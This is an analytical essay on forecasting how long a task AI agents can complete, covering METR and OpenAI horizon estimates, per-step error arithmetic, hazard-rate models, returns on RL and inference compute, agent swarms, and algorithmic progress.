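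The 80% figures deserve little weight. They are much further from the data than the 50% figures, because they come from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The rounding of OpenAI's percentages alone can move them by several minutes.

Several things contribute to the remaining difference in level, including how the two sides measure length. METR times skilled people who are new to a problem, while OpenAI's estimates are for work that its researchers already know well. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the area may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If that applied in full to OpenAI's tasks, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. He is right that this can't explain the whole gap, but a threefold gap is within the range of error for a single model's horizon. A constant difference in speed also wouldn't make real-world horizons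 grow more slowly.

Another part of the gap may come from how people set up their agents. METR gives an agent clear instructions and working tools, whereas a busy researcher may leave out something the agent needs to know. Even under METR's controlled conditions, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks was 9 minutes with one piece of testing software and 6 minutes with another.

The mix of tasks also has a large effect on the success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those launching one, and 25% of those writing code to serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the rate was 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers divided their requests equally between monitoring and launching runs, agents would succeed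 57% of the time. If they later requested one monitoring task for every nine launches, the rate would fall to 39% even if the agents had not changed. People tend to give a tool harder work as they come to trust it, so internal success rates may well understate how fast agents are improving. The rates could also overstate it if researchers learn which requests fail and stop making them.

These replies narrow the gap but don't close it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Less evidence is also available from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could run a more direct test by timing its own outside professionals on a sample of OpenAI's internal tasks,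 so that both sets of horizons are measured the same way.

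## Why fewer errors per step mean much longer tasks

Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers loss by less than the one before, yet the tasks that agents can complete have been getting longer exponentially. A little arithmetic can reconcile the two. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The agent then finishes with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

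$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its single-step score, but makes the longest task it can complete half the time about ten times as long. When errors are rare, the number of steps in that task is close to $0.69/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore about doubles the task length.

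People often use this arithmetic to argue for pessimism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite lesson. To double the 50% horizon five times, from one step to 32, a model has to raise its accuracy per step from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. These shrinking gains look like a plateau on a chart of test scores, even though each one doubles the horizon.

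### From error rate to task length

A forecaster needs to know how the error rate depends on compute. Suppose it falls as a power of compute, $\varepsilon = aC^{-q}$. Then

$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon} = \frac{0.69}{a}\,C^{q}$$

so task length rises as a power of compute, and the return on compute is $q$.

Task length grows exponentially over time only while compute does. With $q = 0.5$ and compute growing fivefold a year, task length grows by a factor of 2.2 a year. If developers instead added an amount equal to today's compute each year, the first doubling of task length would take 3 years, the second another 12 and the third another 48.

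All of this is arithmetic once you grant four assumptions:

- Steps fail independently and at a constant rate.
- The agent never repairs a mistake.
- The number of steps is proportional to the time a human needs.
- The error rate falls as a power of compute.

Scaling laws show a power law for loss but not for an agent's mistakes, so the last assumption is not an established result. If mistakes fell in proportion to reducible loss, the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 would apply, and fivefold annual growth in compute would lengthen tasks by only a third each year. Task length would double about every 29 months, compared with the seven months METR found. Either the mistakes that ruin tasks become rarer much faster than loss falls, or much of the growth in task length came from other sources, such as better algorithms and RL.

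The error rate may also have a floor. If one step in a thousand fails however good the model is, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken, the 50% horizon can never exceed 693 steps. The return also declines as the horizon approaches this limit, because it equals $q$ times the share of errors that more compute can remove. When that share is half, the return is $q/2$.

### An experiment on execution alone

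Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep carrying out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model's chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the gains didn't seem to shrink with size. But the researchers had at most four sizes from any family, so they didn't fit a scaling law.

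Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. When the earlier answers were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The models made more mistakes when the conversation contained more wrong answers, and increasing their size didn't prevent this. The team suspects this happens because the models learn to predict text, and a conversation full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

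This effect, called self-conditioning, matters when an agent could have recovered from its first mistake, because seeing that mistake makes the agent more likely to make another. It doesn't affect the formula directly, because later mistakes can't make the result any worse if the first one ruins the task.

RL seems to help. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Rewarding success may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern, or they may have benefited from not seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation also helped ordinary models.

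In the final test, models added many numbers in one turn. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. By the formula, GPT-5 made a mistake about once in 9,750 steps and Claude about once in 1,940. Their accuracy per step differs by 0.04 percentage points, but GPT-5's horizon is five times as long.

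Adding numbers is very unlike most work, and Sinha and colleagues consider progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one on online shopping.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, but used minutes of human work instead of steps. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, so its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

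$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive isotope, the agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days.

This model has one adjustable number where METR's curve has two, and Ord judged by eye that it fitted about equally well. It also predicts that the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon and 69 times the 99% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents will succeed at tasks of a given length 99% of the time about three and a half years after they first succeed 50% of the time.

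For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given the noise, that ratio of 3.9 was close enough to the 3.1 that the constant-rate model predicts. The prediction was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. With that 50% horizon, the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

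Some of the discrepancy could be noise. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR then had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen the 50% horizon significantly. A METR researcher wrote in METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But even at 3.5 hours, the ratio would be nearly 8.

Failures on very easy tasks could account for more of the gap between METR's results and Ord's prediction. When the failures of the newer Opus 4.6 on the shortest tasks are counted as successes, the two horizons METR calculated for it differ by a factor of less than 4.5, not far from what Ord predicted. An agent that sometimes misreads instructions, regardless of task length, would fail some short tasks.

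### Tasks that differ in difficulty

The constant-rate model can also produce a large ratio if some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose that at every length, 70% of tasks are easy for an agent and give it a half-life of 10 hours, while the other 30% give it a half-life of 20 minutes. Its overall success rate is

$$P(t) = 0.7 \times 2^{-t/600} + 0.3 \times 2^{-t/20}$$

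with $t$ in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 4 hours 51 minutes and its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, almost exactly what METR measured for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks keep the 80% horizon short, and the easy ones determine the 50% horizon.

Now suppose a new model doubles the half-life on easy tasks and makes no progress on the hard ones. The 50% horizon doubles to 9 hours 42 minutes, but the 80% horizon rises only from 26 minutes to 29. This may be roughly what happened in late 2025. Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but a shorter 80% horizon, at 27 minutes compared with 32.

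Repeated attempts are good evidence that tasks differ in this way, because an agent often succeeds every time or fails every time at a given task. If success depended only on length, an agent that attempted a task at its 50% horizon eight times would get the same result all eight times in fewer than one case in a hundred. Fithian and his coauthor Drew Nguyen calculated that if attempts were independent and the fitted curve were right, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of all METR's sets of repeated attempts. The actual figure was 83%.

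Analysts disagree about how much these differences affect the 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* proposes a tenfold cut. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar statistical model put recent AI models' 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's estimates. He suspects the difference comes from tasks whose length researchers had only estimated.

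### Whether agents fail less as they go on

Another possible explanation for the flat curve is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a curve from survival analysis,

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall length scale. If $k = 1$, the failure rate is constant. It falls during a task if $k$ is less than 1, and rises if $k$ is greater. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had lower failure rates overall, but $k$ showed no clear relation to model size.

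This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its ratio of nearly 11 requires a $k$ of about 0.48, but its estimated $k$ was similar to that of other models.

He may have conceded too soon, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling failure rate. In the invented example, the half-lives for easy and hard tasks stay constant, but hard tasks make up 30% of attempts at the start and only 5% of those still going after an hour's worth of work. The average failure rate falls because most attempts at hard tasks have ended by then.

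*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, and proposes a test that uses repeated attempts. If every task has its own constant failure rate, two successes in a row on one-hour tasks should be as common as one success on two-hour tasks. If they are more common, the failure rate rises during a task. For the typical frontier model in METR's newer data, two successes on one-hour tasks were about as common as one success on 86-minute tasks, which points to a rising rate.

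The result is fragile. It disappears for all ten frontier models in that data when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed with real people. It also depends on the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao acknowledges another reading, that tasks' difficulty for AI may grow faster than the time they take people. The preprint has a single author, who relied heavily on AI assistance for its mathematics.

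If tasks differ in difficulty but each has a constant failure rate, cutting every rate tenfold makes every horizon ten times as long, whatever the mix of difficulties. But if the failure rate changes within tasks, a tenfold cut lengthens horizons by a factor of $10^{1/k}$. That factor is 46 if $k$ really is 0.6 within tasks, but only about 3.3 with Zhao's typical estimate. So two forecasters who agree on how errors fall with compute could still disagree more than tenfold about how much longer tasks will get. Running agents on tasks cut off at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each length, could settle which of them is right.

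Estimates are even more uncertain at high success rates. For a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Extending METR's curve through both of the horizons it reported for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. In a later post, Ord calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

### What the formula leaves out

Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so the formula tends to underestimate how long a task they can complete. An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps, but catches 90% of them in time, makes a fatal mistake only once in a thousand steps. Its 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. If agents keep catching 90% of their mistakes as their accuracy improves, their horizons are ten times as long but grow at the same rate. If the share they catch rises to 99%, their horizons grow tenfold without any improvement in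 accuracy per step, and a forecast based on error rates alone would miss that growth.

In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though pooling people of different ability would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

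Leaving out planning can bias a forecast in either direction. An agent that chooses the wrong approach will fail even if it carries out every step accurately, and a poor choice early in a long project may go unnoticed until much later. If the number of such choices grows faster than the length of the task, the formula is too optimistic. But a good plan can reduce the number of steps. An agent with a programming tool could have added Sinha and colleagues' 2,176 numbers with a few lines of code.

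Missing knowledge makes forecasts too optimistic, especially at high success rates. If 30% of tasks at every length need something the model doesn't know and can't find out, its success rate can't exceed 70%, so it has no 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon is about half what it would otherwise be, but still grows as errors fall. But the share of such tasks probably rises with length, since a month's project requires more kinds of knowledge than an hour's. The 50% horizon would then stop growing at the length at which half of tasks need knowledge the model lacks, until developers found a way to teach it.

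## Returns on reinforcement learning and on inference compute

Developers now rely heavily on RL to make agents accurate enough for long tasks, and RL's share of training compute has grown quickly. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that RL had used as much compute as pretraining.

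A single figure for training compute can therefore hide two different returns. Suppose the time horizon grows in proportion to $P^{0.3}R^{0.1}$, where $P$ is pretraining compute and $R$ is RL compute. Ten times the RL compute then always lengthens the horizon by 26%, but the apparent return on total compute depends on how large RL's share was to begin with:

| RL's share of compute before the increase | Growth in total compute | Apparent return |
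|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1.9-fold | 0.36 |
| 50% | 5.5-fold | 0.14 |

Neither exponent changed, but someone who saw only the totals would think the return had collapsed. The first row also helps explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 even though its training run was probably smaller.

Even separate figures for pretraining and RL wouldn't be enough to forecast capabilities, because the two stages interact. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, after the same amount of RL, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and that this relationship became more consistent as RL compute increased. Other parts of the training recipe also matter. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models with similar training compute can differ substantially in reasoning and instruction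 following.

### How a model learns from checked attempts

RL is simplest when a program can check the answer. Khatri and colleagues started from a common procedure for mathematics, which goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each of 48 problems, reasoning at length before each answer.
2. A program scores every attempt, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
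3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The adjusted model then starts on new problems.

The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every score equals the average.

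In reinforcement learning (RL), a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits on average. An attempt scored this way can include 12,000 tokens of reasoning, whereas pretraining gives the model feedback on every token. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. Long tasks make the problem worse, since an agent that works for a million tokens may still get only one bit at the end.

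This inefficiency lowers the return on RL compute only if it gets worse as training goes on. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic plot but have the same slope. The inefficiency could get worse if attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

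Bits also differ in value. Many of the bits in pretraining are about names, dates and turns of phrase, while a bit from RL is about whether a whole approach worked. Ord himself points out that RL has let AI systems find solutions beyond anything in their training data, which is hard to do by imitation.

### What OpenAI's charts show

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but a later version of the charts shows that each axis covers roughly a hundredfold range.

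In Ord's comparison, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line is about half as steep, he concludes that the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% would then take 10,000 times the RL compute. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, looks similar, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold.

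He then extends the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that using 100 times the training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, has about the same effect as using 1,000 times the inference compute. By his rule, matching that would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute would therefore yield half as much improvement as a tenfold increase in inference compute and a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

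The figure of 10,000 is imprecise. Straight lines through Ord's readings give about 4,300 for the o1 chart and 7,400 for the o3 chart, while S-curves through the same readings give 11,000 and 4,500. If he misread each end of the o1 line by two percentage points, the straight-line estimate could be anywhere from 1,700 to 14,000. But all these figures are far above 100, so the charts support his claim that RL compute brought smaller gains than inference compute in these models.

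It's much less clear that the claim holds elsewhere. Both charts come from one company and show results on one kind of short problem with an easily checked answer. Ord also finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, as his rule predicts for ten times the RL compute. But o3 may have improved for other reasons, in which case RL contributed even less. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, but this can't confirm the rule because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute. The comparison with pretraining is even weaker, since one of the estimates behind it comes from AI systems that play board games.

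### Cheap because it started small

Ord explains that models improved so much once developers started to use RL, even though RL compute brings so little, because RL began at such a small scale that developers could increase it enormously at little cost. He estimates that by November 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by nearly a million. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected room for one more cheap tenfold increase. In the November version, he allows for 10 or 100 times more.

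Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are limited and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL compute when it was a small share of the total cost. Better algorithms and more varied training tasks may since have made the curve steeper. Epoch AI cites the example of Khatri and colleagues, whose method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used.

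In Ord's calculation, doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so RL would need 100 times the compute, as inference does, instead of 10,000 times. An algorithm that doubled the slope would raise the return on RL compute as well as reduce the compute needed for today's performance.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether early results from an RL run can predict later ones. They combined existing techniques into a recipe they call ScaleRL and fitted an S-curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved:

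$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before RL and $A$ is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, was also accurate up to 45,000. Based on three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

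The ceiling makes a large difference to long-range forecasts. These two invented curves agree at 10 and 100 units of compute, but the second has no ceiling below 100%, because the failure rate falls by 27% with every tenfold increase:

| RL compute | S-curve with a 60% ceiling | Power law for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 56% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 77% |

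If the first curve described an agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks, more RL alone could never raise its 80% horizon to eight hours. With the second curve, the horizon would reach eight hours soon after the last row.

Khatri and colleagues chose the S-curve because it gave more stable fits than a power law. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. It also tests a formula with no plateau, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. On average, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation over the range used to fit them. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, while those for coding and planning varied more.

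A ceiling also applies only to a particular model, recipe and set of problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. The main runs reused the same roughly 53,000 problems, so new problems might have raised the ceiling further. A forecaster could predict the curve for every run correctly and still fail to anticipate the next model's higher ceiling.

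### Tasks with many steps

Khatri and colleagues studied mathematics and code, leaving agents that act over many turns to future work. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated much further, but with small networks that learned two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, from scratch. Game scores didn't extrapolate well because rewards don't rise smoothly as an agent learns, so Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings, as in chess. Two agents play the same levels, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it.

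The ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent would beat one with a tenth of its compute on about four levels in five. This relationship predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute. Zheng and colleagues still argue against expecting such scaling laws in every environment, partly because the best model size in Craftax didn't always increase with compute.

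There is some evidence that longer tasks don't lower the return on compute. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites Hilton and colleagues (2023), who found that a longer task changes the coefficient in an RL scaling law but not the exponent. If this holds for language-model agents, training on longer tasks will take more compute, but each further tenfold increase will help as much as it does on short tasks.

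So far such agents have been harder to train than this suggests. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes RL for research agents that use tools over more than 75 turns. Running the usual method for longer was inefficient. Early on, the agents wasted long, expensive attempts, and later they could stop improving because their behavior had become too narrow. To address this, the developers first had the agents learn from another model, then lengthened tasks gradually and intervened when the agents' behavior became too uniform.

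Returns also depend on the reward and the underlying model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to plan trips. Larger models did better under every reward, but the size of their advantage depended on which reward was used. The study identifies the model's capacity before RL as a main bottleneck. None of these experiments shows the return for a frontier agent on tasks that take people days.

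### Longer reasoning and its cost

RL also teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning, which increases the compute needed for every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gain from longer reasoning from the gain at equal length. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumes it came from. For each of three benchmarks, he plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and measured how far the older model fell below this line. He took that gap as the gain at equal length and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

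| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

An earlier Epoch AI analysis attributed about half the gain to RL and half to inference compute. But it attributed all of the newer model's improvement with reasoning switched off to RL, even though the model still generated about twice as much text as its predecessor in that mode.

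The split is somewhat artificial, because the older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens without RL to teach it how to use them. The split still matters for costs, because a developer pays for training once but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI doubts that the extra cost will last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models catch up, reasoning gets more concise and hardware gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that small models may be worse in practice than their benchmark scores suggest, and that the decline in cost could slow.

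This contradicts Ord less than it might seem to, because he is concerned with what extra compute achieves with the methods available at the time. Most of the fall in cost comes from better methods and cheaper hardware, which can make long reasoning affordable without raising the return on it. If each year's hardest tasks needed ten times as much inference compute and its cost fell tenfold, attempting them would cost the same as before.

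Ord and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disagree more directly about agents. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord measures an agent's cost per hour of human work it replaces. For example, an agent that costs \$10 to run on a task that takes a person two hours costs \$5 an hour. He found moderate evidence that this hourly cost is rising exponentially at the frontier. Redwood Research found that the ratio of agent cost to human cost did not increase at successive models' 50% horizons. When it capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months.

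If Redwood Research is right, rising spending can't explain most of the recent growth in horizons. Spending more per task could then lengthen horizons beyond the current trend.

In autumn 2026 Ord asked whether ten times as many tokens help an AI as much as ten times as much time helps a person. If an AI needed 100 times the tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long, its cost relative to a person's would rise tenfold each time tasks became ten times longer. Redwood Research found no such increase among the tasks that agents completed. This result is encouraging, but it excludes the tasks they failed, where extra tokens may have helped least.

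### Many agents at once

A developer can also spend inference compute on many agents at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes such groups as a possible new way to turn compute into performance, at least up to a point.

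Naam argues that adding agents mostly speeds up work and helps little on the hardest problems. He says the clearest evidence from larger teams points to gains that are logarithmic at best, though he acknowledges that the experiments are imperfect and too few.

If an agent has a chance $p$ of solving a problem, then $k$ independent attempts include at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 1\%$, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success. At one in a million, a thousand attempts give 0.1%. In both cases, someone still has to recognize the right answer. Dividing work among agents also has limits. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, many agents can finish it at most ten times as fast as one agent.

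The Navier–Stokes run is a striking counterexample only if the number of agents was essential, and Naam points out that the number alone doesn't show what the additional agents contributed. Running the same problem with 100 agents would be more informative. OpenAI's models have also solved many open problems with much less compute. According to *AI #189*, an October 2026 newsletter, they solved 90 of the top 500 open mathematics problems, among others, using an average of three hours of high-end compute per question.

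But older experiments may underestimate what teams of agents can now do. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Models had to learn to use long reasoning before it improved their results, and something similar may be true of cooperation. Understanding AI warns that groups of agents may be prone to groupthink, which would make their attempts less independent and extra agents less useful.

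### A one-time gain or a new rate

At least part of the growth since 2024 must have been a one-time gain. Suppose RL compute grew 100-fold a year while it was catching up with pretraining. Once the two are equal and total compute grows fivefold a year, RL compute can grow only fivefold unless pretraining gets a shrinking share. RL compute would then grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year instead of two. If the return on each order of magnitude stayed constant, RL compute would contribute about two-thirds less to annual growth in the time horizon.

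The Epoch Capabilities Index had shown no such slowdown by late 2026, more than a year after Grok 4 apparently reached parity. This counts against the idea that cheap RL compute explains all of the faster progress. It's weaker evidence that the new rate will last, because Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached parity. If he was right, the slowdown might only now be starting, which fits the LessWrong post's prediction of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

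More efficient RL, larger base models and cheaper inference could each make up for the slower growth in RL compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord describes the gains from all kinds of compute scaling as steady but time-limited, because they depend on exponentially growing inputs. The post-2024 rate of progress therefore looks more like the result of successive temporary gains than of a stable return on compute. It could continue for years, but only if developers keep finding new sources of improvement about as fast as the old ones run out.

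## Better algorithms and AI help with AI research

Better algorithms and data can also keep progress going, but FLOP counts don't include them. These improvements probably account for some of the 20 points that the best Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score has seemed to gain from each tenfold increase in training compute.

How much they account for depends on how fast methods were improving. Suppose the index depends only on effective compute, and better methods multiply effective compute by $a$ each year. Since the index rose by 14 points a year while compute grew fivefold, a tenfold increase in compute with methods held fixed is then worth

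$$\frac{14}{\log_{10}(5a)}$$

points on the index.

| Algorithmic progress per year ($a$) | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points a year if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| 2-fold | 14 | 4 |
| 3-fold | 12 | 6 |
| 10-fold | 8 | 8 |
| 50-fold | 6 | 10 |

Every row fits the same 14 points a year, so the trend alone can't tell a forecaster which row is right. The rows only come apart when compute grows at a different rate. (The last column assumes that researchers would keep improving their methods at the same pace without more compute for experiments, which is doubtful.)

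### Estimating algorithmic progress

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. The essay's best guess, which also covers post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Several analyses of automated AI research have used 3-fold a year, which is near the bottom of this interval.

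One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute over the years, and fit a line through them. There are usually only a handful of such models, and the line can be implausibly steep, with one estimate at 30,000-fold a year.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI models, using compute and release date to explain capability. The essay's author did this in an earlier paper, assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

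An example shows why the assumption matters so much. Suppose one developer uses ten times as much training compute as another in the same year, and its model scores 20 points higher. Suppose also that scores at a fixed amount of training compute rise by 10 points a year. If the two developers have the same methods, tenfold compute is worth 20 points, so a year of better methods is worth $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the compute. But if half of the gap came from the larger developer's better methods, tenfold compute is worth 10 points, and a year of better methods is worth 10 times the compute.

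Any estimate of algorithmic progress depends on an estimate of the return on compute. When extra compute improves performance less, a given improvement in methods appears to save more compute. A forecaster who takes the return on compute from one study and the rate of algorithmic progress from another may be combining numbers that can't both be true.

### Getting there first and catching up

Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Following a fixed test score over time shows how quickly other developers can match an existing result with less compute. Unlike the first developer, they can train on the stronger model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute.

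Nobody could have made that saving before BERT existed. A developer building the world's most capable model has no better model to copy, so compute savings are probably smaller at the frontier than among followers. The catch-up rate is suitable for forecasting when a cheap model will complete day-long tasks, but using it to forecast the longest task any agent can complete would give dates that are too early. But distillation can't explain all the high estimates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found extremely fast progress.

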